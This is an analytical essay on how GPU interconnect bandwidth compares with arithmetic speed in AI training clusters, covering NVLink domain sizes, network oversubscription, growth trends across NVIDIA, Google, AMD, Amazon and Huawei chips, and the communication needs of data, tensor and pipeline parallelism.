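For many jobs, a GB200 is better connected than an H100, even though its per-GPU ratios above are much worse, because it can reach 71 other GPUs over NVLink and an H100 can reach only seven. A more useful measure than these ratios is the effective bandwidth of a group of GPUs, which is the amount of data each GPU sends over all its links during an exchange, divided by the time the exchange takes.

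In an all-to-all among 32 H100s in four servers, each GPU splits its data into 32 pieces of 1 MB, keeps one and sends the other 31. Seven pieces go to GPUs in the same server over NVLink, which takes 16 microseconds. The other 24 go to other servers over InfiniBand, which takes 480 microseconds. The two transfers run at the same time, so each GPU sends 31 MB in 480 microseconds, an effective bandwidth of 65 GB/s.

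In a GB200 NVL72 rack, all 31 pieces travel over NVLink at the full 900 GB/s, and the exchange takes 34 microseconds, 14 times as fast as on the H100. Almost none of the gain comes from faster links, since a B200 in an eight-GPU server with the same 400 Gb/s network card would still need 480 microseconds, even though its NVLink is twice as fast as the H100's. For computation to last as long as this exchange, the H100 has to perform 15,300 16-bit operations for each byte it sends, and the GB200 only 2,800.

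For a group that fills several whole domains, the effective bandwidth of an all-to-all is

scale-out bandwidth × (group size − 1) ÷ (group size − domain size),

as long as the scale-out links are the slower part. The next table applies this to larger groups, in GB/s per GPU. It assumes peak speeds, no latency and an even spread of data.

| GPUs in the all-to-all | H100, 8-GPU servers | GB200 NVL72 | Rubin NVL72 |
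|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 450 | 900 | 1,500 |
| 32 | 65 | 900 | 1,500 |
| 64 | 56 | 900 | 1,500 |
| 144 | 53 | 99 | 397 |
| 576 | 51 | 57 | 228 |

Bandwidth per GPU drops sharply beyond 8 GPUs with the H100, but only beyond 72 in the newer racks. DeepSeek-V3 used 64-way expert parallelism and had to spread each group of experts over eight servers. The same group would fit inside one NVL72 rack. Beyond the rack, the GB200 has less bandwidth relative to its compute than either the H100 or Rubin. In an all-to-all among 576 GPUs, it needs about 44,000 FLOP per byte at 16 bits, compared with 19,500 for the H100 and 17,500 for Rubin.

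An all-reduce slows down much less than an all-to-all when it crosses servers, because the GPUs in each server can add up their numbers before sending them out. Suppose each of the 32 H100s holds a 64 MB array. The eight GPUs in a server first combine their arrays over NVLink, so that each ends up with an 8 MB block of the server's sum. Each GPU then exchanges only this block with its counterparts in the other three servers, sending 12 MB over InfiniBand. Finally, the GPUs in each server share the finished blocks over NVLink. The NVLink steps take 249 microseconds and the InfiniBand step takes 240, for a total of 489. If the software splits the array into slices and overlaps the steps, the total falls to little more than 249. The NVL72 rack takes 138 microseconds, so it is between 1.8 and 3.5 times as fast. For the all-to-all it is 14 times as fast, because every piece of data is different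 and the GPUs can't add any of them up on the way.

Switches can reduce the traffic of an all-reduce further if they do some of the adding. *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) shows why each GPU must otherwise handle nearly twice the size of its array. To sum one number from each of N GPUs, the GPUs must exchange at least N − 1 messages before any of them has the total. The other N − 1 GPUs must then each receive at least one more message, which brings the minimum to 2(N − 1) messages, or nearly two per GPU. If the switch does the adding, each GPU sends its number once and receives the total once, which roughly halves the load on its links.

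NVIDIA builds this function into its NVLink switches under the name SHARP. NVIDIA says that on Rubin, SHARP reduces all-reduce traffic by up to 50%, which shortens the running time of tensor-parallel work by up to 20%. If both figures described the same job, communication would have taken about 40% of its running time without SHARP. Both figures are the manufacturer's best cases, and SHARP's summing does not help with all-to-all communication.

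A bigger domain also speeds up the exchange of gradients between racks that data parallelism requires. If each domain holds one copy of the model, it exchanges one set of gradients with the others, however many GPUs it contains. For 100 GB of gradients, up to 200 GB must leave each domain. This takes half a second with the eight network cards of an H100 server and 56 milliseconds with the 72 cards of a GB200 rack, each no faster than those in the server. But the rack also has nine times as many GPUs, so the faster exchange helps only if each training step contains enough text to keep them all busy.

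Domain size has not grown steadily. In the DGX-1, each GPU had direct NVLink connections to only four of the other seven, so messages to the other three had to take an indirect route. NVIDIA's *NVSwitch and DGX-2* (2018) describes a server that joined 16 V100s through 12 switches, but the A100 and H100 servers went back to eight GPUs. A comparison table by Sun lists 576 dies in one rack for the planned Rubin Ultra. NVIDIA intended to put four dies in each package, so the rack would have 144 GPUs by the count used here, twice as many as an NVL72.

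### Switch levels and oversubscription

The effective bandwidths above hold only if the scale-out network can carry everything the cards send, which depends on how the operator arranges the switches.

Network engineers measure a network's capacity by its bisection bandwidth. They divide the machines into two equal halves with as few links between them as possible, and add up the bandwidth of those links. The DGX-2 has a bisection bandwidth of 2.4 TB/s counting both directions, or 1.2 TB/s each way. The eight V100s in each half can send 150 GB/s each, or 1.2 TB/s in total, so they can all send to the other half at full speed. On the same measure, the 36 Rubin GPUs in half a rack can send 54 TB/s to the other half. Two whole racks, with twice as many GPUs on each side, can exchange only 14.4 TB/s each way over the scale-out network.

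A cluster of many racks has far too many cards for one switch. The Spectrum-6 switch chip that NVIDIA designed for Rubin clusters carries 102.4 Tb/s through 128 ports of 800 Gb/s, twice as many ports as the previous chip. Dotson (2026) reports in *Nvidia tackles AI factory scaling bottlenecks with open rack designs* that Meta is adopting Spectrum-6 to connect its Vera Rubin systems. To link more machines, operators arrange switches in levels. Each "leaf" switch connects network cards to "spine" switches, which connect all the leaves.

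If each 128-port leaf switch uses 64 ports for network cards and 64 for spine switches, it has as much bandwidth to the spines as to the cards, and the network has full bisection bandwidth. Two levels of 128-port switches can then support 128 leaves, with 8,192 ports for cards. Each Rubin GPU uses two of these ports, so the network can connect 4,096 GPUs, or about 57 racks. Connecting more GPUs requires either a third level of switches, which adds cables and delay, or several parallel networks.

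Operators can save money by giving each leaf fewer connections to the spine. With 96 ports for cards and 32 for spines, the same two levels serve 12,288 ports instead of 8,192, with 160 switches instead of 192. The network is then oversubscribed three to one, so if every GPU sends data beyond its own leaf at once, each gets a third of its rated speed. Rubin's speed then falls from 200 GB/s to 67, and its 16-bit ratio rises from 20,000 FLOP per byte to 60,000. Traffic between GPUs on the same leaf keeps its full speed.

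Meta made this trade in the cluster it used for Llama 3. Groups of 3,072 GPUs had full bisection bandwidth, but the links between groups were oversubscribed seven to one. In the worst case, an H100 would have had about 7 GB/s to send data to another group, compared with 50 GB/s within its own. Meta could accept this because its engineers arranged the parallelism so that the least demanding traffic crossed between groups. This limit would not appear on the GPU's specification sheet, and two companies with identical racks can connect them with very different networks.

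Congestion can slow down even a network with full bisection bandwidth. Many paths connect any two leaves, and if the switches ignore load when choosing a path, two large transfers can end up sharing one link at half speed each while another link sits idle. A collective operation finishes only when its slowest transfer does, so one such collision can delay the whole group. Several GPUs may also send to the same destination at once, which exceeds the receiver's bandwidth however good the network is. MoE models make this more likely because many tokens can go to the same expert.

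NVIDIA acknowledges that expert traffic can overwhelm traditional Ethernet and cause lost packets. Its remedy is to have switches move traffic onto less busy paths and network cards send more slowly before queues build up. This can bring delivered bandwidth closer to the rated bandwidth, but can't raise it above that or make up for missing spine connections.

### Links between data centres

Bandwidth falls much further between sites. A 100 MW data centre holds about 40,000 Rubin GPUs, according to NVIDIA, and their network cards can together send 64,000 Tb/s. Current optical equipment for links between data centres carries 800 Gb/s per wavelength, and about 32 such wavelengths fit into the standard band of a fibre, which gives the fibre a total of 25.6 Tb/s. Matching the cards' full speed would therefore take 2,500 fibre pairs and 80,000 optical transceivers at each end.

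With 100 pairs of fibres, still a very large connection, each GPU's share would be 64 Gb/s, or 8 GB/s. This is 4% of its rated scale-out bandwidth and close to what a V100 had. A job that spread its traffic evenly over both sites would need about 500,000 operations per byte sent between them at 16 bits, and more than two million at 8 bits. These ratios rule out splitting a layer or a set of experts over two sites. Data parallelism is the natural choice because the sites exchange gradients only once per step, and the GPUs within each site can sum theirs first.

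Distance also adds delay. Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in glass, so a message and its reply take a millisecond between sites 100 km apart. In that time, a Rubin GPU sending at full speed sends another 200 MB before its network card receives a signal that the distant link is congested. NVIDIA's product for multi-site clusters, Spectrum-XGS, therefore adjusts its congestion control to the distance. This helps operators fill the links they have, but the number of fibres still limits the total capacity.

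### What a 72-GPU domain leaves unsolved

A run on 100,000 GPUs spans about 1,400 NVL72 racks. Engineers can keep tensor parallelism inside the rack, and expert parallelism too if 72 GPUs are enough for it, but gradients and the activations passed between pipeline stages must cross the scale-out network. Models whose experts need more than one rack face the drop in bandwidth shown in the second table. An all-to-all over two Rubin racks has an effective bandwidth of 397 GB/s, about a quarter of the speed within one rack. At 8 bits, a GPU then needs 44,000 operations per byte to stay busy instead of 11,700. NVIDIA describes Rubin's network cards as fast enough for GPUs to take full part in expert traffic without a bottleneck at the edge of the network, but this is accurate only for models that do at least that much work per byte.

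Latency takes up a larger share of communication time as links get faster. If each GPU splits 16 MB among all the GPUs in its domain, the transfer takes 31 microseconds on a server of 8 H100s and 10.5 on 72 Rubin GPUs. If starting the exchange and waiting for all the GPUs to be ready adds 5 microseconds in both cases, that delay is 14% of the total on the H100s and 32% on Rubin. The delays also add up over a run because, as Erdil and Schneider-Joseph stress, a model has to compute its layers one after another and finish one batch before starting the next. Adding GPUs to the domain doesn't shorten either sequence.

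A failure in a larger domain affects more GPUs at once. While training Llama 3 on about 16,000 H100s, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. At the same average rate per GPU, an eight-GPU server would have one interruption about every 260 days and a 72-GPU rack about every 29. The same total number of GPUs would fail equally often in racks or servers, but a job that needs all 72 GPUs in a rack loses the use of all of them when one breaks, unless it has spares.

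Rubin racks can keep running through some of these faults. Operators can replace NVLink switch trays while the rack is working, and NVIDIA's software reroutes traffic around a switch that goes offline, so the GPUs share the remaining bandwidth. A fault in a compute tray is more disruptive because technicians have to take the tray and its four GPUs out of service to repair it. A job that runs in groups of 64 can tolerate the loss of two compute trays per rack, but it leaves a ninth of the GPUs idle until something fails.

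## How fast the gap has grown

The forecast that communication will limit AI scaling assumes that chips' arithmetic speeds up faster than the links between them. Gholami and colleagues estimated that, over about 20 years, the peak FLOP/s of server hardware tripled every two years, while memory bandwidth grew 1.6-fold and interconnect bandwidth 1.4-fold every two years. Over the whole period, they grew 60,000-fold, 100-fold and 30-fold, respectively. Compute grew by 73% a year and interconnect bandwidth by 18%, so the ratio of compute to interconnect bandwidth rose by about 46% a year.

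Data on NVIDIA's GPUs since 2016 support the direction of this trend but not its speed. The ratio of 16-bit compute to NVLink bandwidth rose by about 23% a year over the decade, but by only 5% a year from 2022. These rates depend heavily on which chips, links and number formats are compared.

### What a 20-year series mixes together

The compute series in *AI and Memory Wall* begins with the R10000, a 1990s processor. Gholami and colleagues chose it as the baseline because it was used to report the training cost of LeNet-5, an early neural network for reading handwritten digits. For interconnect bandwidth, they fitted a single line through "different generations of interconnections".

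Different kinds of link have improved at very different rates. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, studied 47 accelerators in *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023). The study puts the PCIe bandwidth of such chips at 32 GB/s in 2011 and 128 GB/s in 2023, counting both directions, which is growth of 12% a year, or 1.26-fold every two years. NVLink grew 1.8-fold every two years from the P100 to Rubin. The 1.4-fold rate lies between the two, as expected for a line that covers both slow general-purpose links and fast specialised ones. A series that switches from PCIe to NVLink also includes a one-time jump, because the P100's NVLink was five times as fast as its PCIe connection.

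Number formats can distort the compute side even more. An A100 performs 19.5 TFLOP/s on 32-bit numbers with its ordinary cores and 312 TFLOP/s on 16-bit numbers with its tensor cores, a 16-fold difference within one chip. If a 20-year series started with the ordinary speed and ended with the tensor-core speed, hardware that actually improved 2.3-fold every two years would appear to improve 3.0-fold. The paper refers to peak FLOPS without specifying the number format.

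The long series is still good evidence that compute outgrew interconnects. Their total growth differs by a factor of 2,000, and removing a 16-fold format effect would leave a factor of 125. But the interconnect rate of 1.4-fold every two years doesn't describe PCIe or NVLink, and neither that rate nor the threefold rate for compute is a safe basis for predicting the next generation of GPUs.

### Epoch AI's estimates

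Epoch AI found in 2023 that speed on 32-bit numbers doubled every 2.3 years (35% a year) and memory bandwidth about every four years (19% a year). It gave no trend for interconnect bandwidth, although it had figures for 45 chips, or for 16-bit tensor-core speed, for which it had figures for only eight. The study's 2.3-year doubling time excludes the gains from tensor cores, though people sometimes quote it as the growth rate of AI arithmetic in general. On average, chips with tensor cores ran 16-bit arithmetic about eight times as fast as their own 32-bit arithmetic, a gain that would take about seven years at the 32-bit growth rate. The H100 ran it about 15 times as fast.

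NVLink has kept up with 32-bit arithmetic done without tensor cores, as it has with 64-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI's hardware data lists 11 TFLOP/s for the P100, 67 for the H100 and 80 for Blackwell Ultra, the chip in the GB300. Dividing these figures by each chip's NVLink bandwidth gives about 140, 150 and 90 FLOP per byte.

Epoch AI's later estimates of compute growth range from 20% to 60% a year, depending on what they include:

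- Raw operations per second grew by around 20% a year in Epoch AI's introduction to its hardware database, which treats tensor cores and reduced precision as a separate source of improvement.
- Speed on 16-bit numbers grew by 36% a year in Epoch AI's dataset, which runs to October 2025.
- Machine learning performance per chip has grown by roughly 60% a year since 2015, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview it updated in November 2026.

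The 36% figure needs care because the 16-bit series behind it mixes speeds with and without tensor cores. It lists the A100 at 78 TFLOP/s and the H100 at 130, both without tensor cores, but the B200 at 2,200 with them. The series rises 80-fold from the V100 to Blackwell Ultra, while tensor-core speed alone rose 20-fold. The dataset also includes gaming and workstation cards, so its trend line describes a broad range of chips, not just those that companies buy for the largest clusters.

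None of these estimates includes a growth rate for links. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) instead introduced an index for serving models that combines communication between chips with memory and FLOP/s. Using this index and chip sales, Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. If memory and links had both fallen steadily behind arithmetic, capacity should have grown more slowly than compute. The index doesn't separate the effect of links from that of memory, and faster memory may explain most of the difference.

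### Fitting the NVIDIA series

The calculation below uses seven NVIDIA GPUs, from the P100 to Rubin, to avoid mixing link types and formats. It fits a straight line to the logarithms of their speeds over time and converts the slope into a yearly growth rate. The table also gives the rate calculated from the first and last chips alone.

| First GPU included | NVLink, fitted | NVLink, first to last | 16-bit compute, fitted | 16-bit compute, first to last | 16-bit ratio, fitted |
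|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 (2016) | 31% | 34% | 61% | 69% | 23% |
| V100 (2017) | 28% | 29% | 49% | 47% | 16% |
| A100 (2020) | 30% | 31% | 51% | 53% | 17% |
| H100 (2022) | 32% | 35% | 39% | 42% | 5% |

NVLink's growth is close to 30% a year for every start year, while the growth of 16-bit compute falls from 61% to 39% as the early chips drop out. The P100 makes the largest difference because it is the only GPU in the series without tensor cores. Including it adds 12 percentage points to compute's fitted growth but only three to NVLink's.

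The 8-bit series has only four GPUs, starting with the H100. Compute grew by 63% a year on a fitted trend and by 72% a year from the first GPU to the last. The rates differ because much of the growth came with Rubin, the last GPU. The 8-bit ratio therefore rose by 23% or 28% a year, depending on the method. Two analysts who both start with the H100 and end with Rubin could correctly calculate that the gap grew by 5% a year or by 28%.

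A third option is to use the fastest format each GPU offers, which is 16-bit up to the A100, 8-bit on the H100 and 4-bit from Blackwell on. By this measure, compute grew by 110% a year from the P100 to Rubin, and FLOP per byte grew by 56% a year. Numbers in shorter formats take fewer bytes to send, so FLOP per number sent grew more slowly, by 36% a year.

From the V100 to Rubin, scale-out network bandwidth per GPU and 16-bit compute both grew by 47% a year. From the A100 to Rubin, bandwidth grew by 41% a year and compute by 53%.

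### Seven points from one company

The fitted growth rates have wide error ranges. For the full series, the 95% range for growth in the 16-bit ratio runs from 12% to 36% a year. For the four GPUs since the H100, it runs from a fall of 7% a year to a rise of 19%, so it is unclear from those points whether the 16-bit gap is growing. Even these ranges are probably too narrow, because they are calculated as if each GPU were an independent draw with random error. The GB200 and GB300, for example, have the same NVLink and 16-bit speed, so they amount to little more than one observation.

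One company's decision about one chip can also change the trend. At the speed NVIDIA announced for Rubin in January 2026, NVLink bandwidth would have grown by 41% a year from the H100, almost exactly as fast as 16-bit compute. The October revision reduced this to 35%. Launches and first deliveries can be many months apart, but the choice of date matters less because it changes the growth rates of compute and bandwidth together. If the H100 and Rubin were three and a half years apart instead of four, NVLink's growth would rise from 35% to 41% a year, but the compute-to-bandwidth ratio would still grow by between 5% and 6% a year.

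Small differences in these rates become large over a decade. Rubin's 16-bit ratio is about 2,700 FLOP per byte. If it kept growing at the rate fitted from the H100, it would reach about 4,500 in 2036, compared with 12,000 at the rate fitted from the V100 and 21,600 at the rate fitted from the P100.

A forecast also should not extend the growth rate from 2016 to 2026 as if the steps that produced it were available again. NVIDIA could add tensor cores only once, and it can't keep shortening number formats for long. Epoch AI considers most of the easy gains from lower precision already captured, since common formats have already dropped from 32 bits to 8 or 4 and can go little or no further. The ratio in 8-bit and 4-bit formats may still rise for a while, because a company could devote more of each chip to circuits for those formats, as NVIDIA did with Rubin.

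Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA chips supplied over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use at the end of 2025, so NVIDIA's design choices affect most of the industry. The rest came from other companies' chips, which have different ratios of compute to interconnect bandwidth.

### Google, AMD, Amazon and Huawei

The table below applies the same definition to other accelerators, using the makers' published specifications. Link bandwidth is the one-way total across all of a chip's scale-up links. TPUs (tensor processing units) are Google's accelerators. AMD and Huawei announced the figures for the MI455X and Ascend 950 before launch, and the final specifications may differ, as Rubin's did.

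| Chip | Year | 16-bit TFLOP/s | 8-bit TFLOP/s | Links, GB/s | Ratio, 16-bit | Ratio, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU v4 | 2021 | 275 | – | 300 | 920 | – |
| Google TPU v5p | 2023 | 459 | – | 600 | 770 | – |
| Google Ironwood (TPU v7) | 2025 | 2,307 | 4,614 | 600 | 3,800 | 7,700 |
| AMD MI300X | 2023 | 1,307 | 2,615 | 448 | 2,900 | 5,800 |
| AMD MI355X | 2025 | 2,517 | 5,033 | 538 | 4,700 | 9,400 |
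| AMD MI455X | 2026 | – | 20,000 | 1,800 | – | 11,100 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 2024 | 667 | 1,299 | 640 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 2025 | 671 | 2,517 | 1,280 | 520 | 2,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 2025 | 752 | – | 392 | 1,900 | – |
| Huawei Ascend 950 | 2026 | – | 1,000 | 1,000 | – | 1,000 |

AMD's chips have followed the same pattern as NVIDIA's, with somewhat higher ratios in 2023 and 2025. The MI455X would have an 8-bit ratio close to Rubin's 11,700, but with more arithmetic and faster links.

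Google's ratio fell slightly from the TPU v4 to the v5p, then rose fivefold with Ironwood because Google raised 16-bit speed from 459 to 2,307 TFLOP/s and left link bandwidth unchanged. This is the largest jump in the table, and someone who fitted a line to Google's chips up to 2023 would have predicted a fall.

By contrast, Amazon halved its 16-bit ratio of compute to link bandwidth between Trainium2 and Trainium3, because link speed doubled while 16-bit compute speed stayed almost the same. The 8-bit ratio changed little, because 8-bit compute speed and link speed both roughly doubled. Rubin has to do about six times as many 8-bit operations as Trainium3 for each byte sent over its links to keep its arithmetic units busy.

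Huawei's announced Ascend 950 has the lowest 8-bit ratio of all, partly because its arithmetic is slow. US export controls restrict Huawei's access to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures nearly all leading AI chips, and Huawei has relied on a separate manufacturing chain. Because each of its chips does less arithmetic, Huawei has to join more of them to do the same work, and fast links make that easier. A low ratio therefore doesn't make a chip better. The Ascend 950's links will rarely slow it down, since it has more than half of the MI455X's link bandwidth, but it has only a twentieth of the MI455X's 8-bit speed.

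### How the links are arranged

How much of a GPU's total link bandwidth is available between two chips depends on the network. NVIDIA's switches let a GPU use all of its NVLink bandwidth to reach any other GPU in the domain. The eight MI355X GPUs in a server are instead connected directly, with a link between each pair that carries about 77 GB/s each way. When all eight exchange data at once, each can use its full 538 GB/s. When only two work together, they can use just one link unless the software relays data through the others. The two-chip matrix multiplication from the first section performs 4,096 operations per byte sent. A pair of MI355Xs would need about 33,000 to stay busy over one link, so it could reach only an eighth of its peak speed.

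Ironwood's links form a three-dimensional torus, a grid in which each chip connects to six neighbours and the edges wrap around. This lets Google join up to 9,216 chips in one scale-up network, far more than NVIDIA's 72, without large numbers of switches. But data for a distant chip has to pass through others and takes up bandwidth on each link it crosses. In a block of 64 chips, arranged four by four by four, an average message crosses three links. In an all-to-all, each chip can therefore send about 200 GB/s instead of 600. To stay busy, it needs close to 12,000 operations per byte at 16 bits, compared with 2,800 for a GB200 in an NVL72 rack. An all-reduce slows down much less, because each chip can add its numbers to a running sum and pass the result to a neighbour.

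SemiAnalysis' *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (2026) reports that Google's TPU v8i will use a different network layout, called Boardfly. It also contains the first independent measurements of Ironwood serving an open model, Qwen3.5 397B, at 8 bits. Ironwood delivered up to 50% more performance per dollar than the B200 and B300, even though its 8-bit compute-to-bandwidth ratio is about one and a half times theirs. That result covers only one model and a simple setup in which the same chips process prompts and generate answers. SemiAnalysis also compares Ironwood with NVIDIA's 72-GPU GB300 rack, where separate GPUs handle the two steps, but calls that comparison "apples to bananas". The B200 and B300 result still shows that a chip with a higher compute-to-bandwidth ratio can be the better purchase when its price is low enough and the job doesn't depend heavily on the links.

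### A design choice or a technical limit

Three versions of one NVIDIA chip show most clearly that the ratio is partly a choice. The H100 has a 16-bit ratio of 2,200. The H800, its export version with slower NVLink, has a ratio of about 4,900. Later US export rules limited arithmetic instead of link bandwidth, and NVIDIA responded with the H20, which has 148 TFLOP/s and the H100's full 450 GB/s of NVLink. Its ratio is about 330, lower than the H800's by a factor of 15.

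Chipmakers can easily lower the ratio by cutting compute, but few customers would choose an H20 over an H100 at the same price. Adding bandwidth without giving up anything else is harder. Gholami and colleagues see fundamental challenges in raising a chip's peak compute and memory bandwidth together, but argue that designers could sacrifice some peak compute for a better balance. Amazon has done something similar with link bandwidth rather than memory bandwidth. Its Trainium3 has half the 8-bit speed of a GB300 GPU but 40% more link bandwidth.

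Prices suggest that the cost of link bandwidth has been harder to reduce than the cost of arithmetic. Epoch AI gives a release price of $5,700 for the P100 and $34,000 for the H100. A dollar bought about 14 MB/s of one-way NVLink bandwidth in 2016 and about 13 MB/s in 2022, while the amount of 16-bit arithmetic it bought rose almost eightfold. These are prices for whole chips, and the H100's price also reflects strong demand and expensive memory, so they don't measure what the links cost to make. But they are consistent with a market in which designers can add arithmetic cheaply but must pay full price for each additional link.

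Arithmetic speed also varies more than link bandwidth from one maker to another. Among the newest chips from NVIDIA and the four companies in the table, 8-bit speed ranges from 1,000 to 20,000 TFLOP/s, a factor of 20, while link bandwidth ranges from 600 to 1,800 GB/s, a factor of three. Designers seem to have much less freedom to vary link bandwidth than arithmetic speed, though Huawei's manufacturing limits explain some of the spread in arithmetic speed.

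NVLink bandwidth has grown by about 30% a year, whichever GPU the series starts with. That growth should have slowed if a technical limit had begun to constrain bandwidth more, and so far it hasn't. Most of the change in the ratio has come from how much arithmetic speed NVIDIA added in each format. Links may limit how low a maker can set the ratio on a chip with competitive arithmetic speed, but above that level the ratio depends on what the maker expects customers to run. Google could leave its link bandwidth unchanged while increasing arithmetic speed fivefold only if it expected its own models to perform enough operations per byte to use the extra speed.

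## How much communication a model needs per operation

How many operations a model performs for each byte it sends depends on its dimensions, the number of tokens per step and how engineers split it across GPUs. Engineers can calculate this ratio before a run starts. *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured one training step for each of three GPT-style models with 39 to 145 billion weights, and the traffic matched the amount predicted from the model's dimensions and the split.

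The formulas below use these symbols:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| C | A chip's peak dense speed, in FLOP/s |
| B | The one-way bandwidth of its links, in bytes per second |
| w | Bytes per number in a message (2 at 16 bits, 1 at 8 bits) |
| N | Weights in the model |
| T | Tokens that one copy of the model processes per training step |
| h | The model's width, which is how many numbers represent a token between layers |
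| f | The inner width of a layer's feed-forward part, or of one expert |
| t, p, m | Chips in a tensor-parallel group, pipeline stages, and microbatches per step |

Each layer consists of attention followed by a feed-forward part, which expands every token from h numbers to f and shrinks it back to h. In an MoE model, the experts make up most of the feed-forward part. A forward pass takes about two operations per weight for each token, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass takes four, because it computes gradients for the activations as well as the weights. Training therefore takes about six operations per weight per token, not counting the work of comparing tokens with one another in attention, which is small for short texts.

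### Data parallelism

Each copy of a dense model performs 6NT operations per step and then takes part in an all-reduce of N gradients. It sends about 2N numbers, or 2Nw bytes. (With only two copies, each sends half as much.) If each copy occupies one chip, the arithmetic takes at least as long as the communication when

6NT ÷ C ≥ 2Nw ÷ B,

which simplifies to

T ≥ wC ÷ 3B.

The number of weights cancels out, so a larger model doesn't need more tokens per copy. Splitting a copy across many chips doesn't change the result either, because it reduces each chip's arithmetic and the gradients it sends by the same factor. The next table gives the minimum number of tokens per copy for the scale-out network, with 16-bit gradients.

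| GPU | Tokens per copy, 16-bit arithmetic | Tokens per copy, 8-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 13,200 | 26,400 |
| GB200 | 33,300 | 66,700 |
| GB300 | 16,700 | 33,300 |
| Rubin | 13,300 | 58,300 |

These minimums assume that GPUs can send gradients throughout the step, but the first gradients appear only when the backward pass begins. If the whole all-reduce has to fit into the backward pass, the minimum rises by half, to 19,800 tokens on an H100. How To Scale Your Model makes this assumption and arrives at about 2,475 tokens per GPU. The two figures agree because the eight GPUs in a server first sum their gradients over NVLink and then act as one copy on the scale-out network, so the 19,800 tokens are divided among them.

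Meta trained Llama 3 with 16 million tokens per step across 128 copies of the model, or 125,000 tokens per copy, which is more than nine times the minimum. Even over the cluster's oversubscribed links, at about 7 GB/s per GPU, the minimum would have been about 92,000 tokens per copy. With data parallelism alone on its 16,000 GPUs, Meta would have needed about 40 million tokens per step. Splitting each copy over 128 GPUs reduced the number of copies sharing the batch.

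MoE models need many more tokens per copy. The copies must exchange gradients for all the weights, but the arithmetic for each token uses only the active ones, so the minimum rises in proportion to the ratio of total to active weights. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion per token, a ratio of 18. With 8-bit arithmetic and a 50 GB/s network card per GPU, each copy needs at least 480,000 tokens. DeepSeek used 62.9 million tokens per step and only two copies, so each copy had about 66 times the minimum.

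How To Scale Your Model uses a stricter factor, the number of experts divided by the number each token uses, because it considers the expert layers on their own. That factor is 32 for DeepSeek-V3. For an OpenAI open-weight model that uses 4 of 128 experts, the same source gives a minimum of nearly 80,000 tokens per H100. Engineers can't keep increasing the batch size to meet such minimums, because beyond the critical batch size, extra tokens improve training too little to justify the added compute.

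### Tensor parallelism

The chips in a tensor-parallel group must sum their partial results twice per layer in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass. These sums made up more than 99% of all traffic when Li and colleagues trained GPT-style models.

A typical dense layer has about 12h² weights, so each of t chips performs 24h²/t operations per token in the forward pass. Each of the two all-reduces makes a chip send about 2h numbers, which adds up to 8h bytes at 16 bits. The workload therefore performs about

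3h ÷ t

operations per byte. The number of tokens has cancelled out, so a larger batch doesn't help. Only a wider model or a smaller group of chips does.

GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has a width of 12,288. Split across eight GPUs, it performs 4,600 operations per byte communicated, about twice the minimum needed to keep NVLink from slowing down an H100. Splitting it across sixteen GPUs would bring it close to that minimum.

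This way of splitting becomes wasteful in large groups, because every chip still exchanges activations of the full width h. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph therefore analyse a split in two directions, in which each chip holds a square block of every weight matrix. They calculate how wide the block must be for communication to take no longer than arithmetic. In their formula, C is the number of multiply-accumulates per second (each is one multiplication and one addition, so C is half the FLOP/s), and B is the bandwidth in numbers per second rather than bytes per second.

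1. Each chip holds a block of d′ by d′ weights from each of the two matrices in the feed-forward part. For b tokens, it performs 2d′²b multiply-accumulates in the forward pass and 4d′²b in the backward pass, or 6d′²b in total.
2. It takes part in four all-reduces of d′ × b numbers, and each one requires about twice that many to cross its link. The total is 8d′b numbers.
3. The two times are equal when 6d′²b ÷ C = 8d′b ÷ B, which gives d′ = 4C ÷ 3B.

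| GPU and link | Arithmetic | Messages | Minimum block width d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, NVLink | 16-bit | 16-bit | 2,900 |
| GB200, NVLink | 16-bit | 16-bit | 3,700 |
| Rubin, NVLink | 16-bit | 16-bit | 3,600 |
| Rubin, NVLink | 8-bit | 8-bit | 7,800 |
| Rubin, NVLink | 8-bit | 16-bit | 15,600 |
| H100, InfiniBand | 16-bit | 16-bit | 26,400 |

The number of chips that can share a matrix is inversely proportional to the square of d′, the minimum block width. GPT-3's feed-forward matrices measure 12,288 by 49,152. Each is large enough to split across about 70 H100s, if that many could share one NVLink domain, but only 10 Rubin GPUs at 8 bits. Over InfiniBand, the minimum block is more than twice as wide as the matrix's shorter side, so splitting the matrix across the GPUs of more than a few servers would be communication-bound.

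The matrices in DeepSeek-V3's experts measure only 7,168 by 2,048. Splitting one evenly across two H100s would leave each GPU with too little work to keep it busy, so tensor parallelism offers almost no benefit for these experts.

### Pipeline parallelism

A pipeline stage sends only h numbers per token to the next stage, and it later receives h gradients back. With p stages, each performs 2N/p operations per token in the forward pass, so the workload performs

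2N ÷ phw

operations per byte, where N counts only the active weights of an MoE model. Llama 3's largest version has 405 billion weights and a width of 16,384. With 16 stages, it performs about 1.5 million operations per byte, and an H100 needs 19,800 over InfiniBand. For DeepSeek-V3, also with 16 stages, the figure is about 320,000, against 39,600 at 8 bits.

DeepSeek's latest models have a smaller margin. The connections between their layers carry four vectors of width h per token instead of one, which quadruples the traffic between stages (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). With 16 stages, the larger model, V4-Pro, would perform about 107,000 operations per byte, only about 22% above the 87,500 that Rubin needs at 8 bits. DeepSeek found that the new connections, including their extra arithmetic, lengthened a pipeline stage by 6.7%.

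Pipeline parallelism costs more in idle time than in bandwidth. In the simplest schedule, each stage is idle for a fraction

(p − 1) ÷ (p − 1 + m)

of the step. With 16 stages and 16 microbatches, that is 48%. With 64 microbatches it drops to 19%, but each microbatch then contains a quarter as many tokens, and the chip has to reread its weights from memory for each one.

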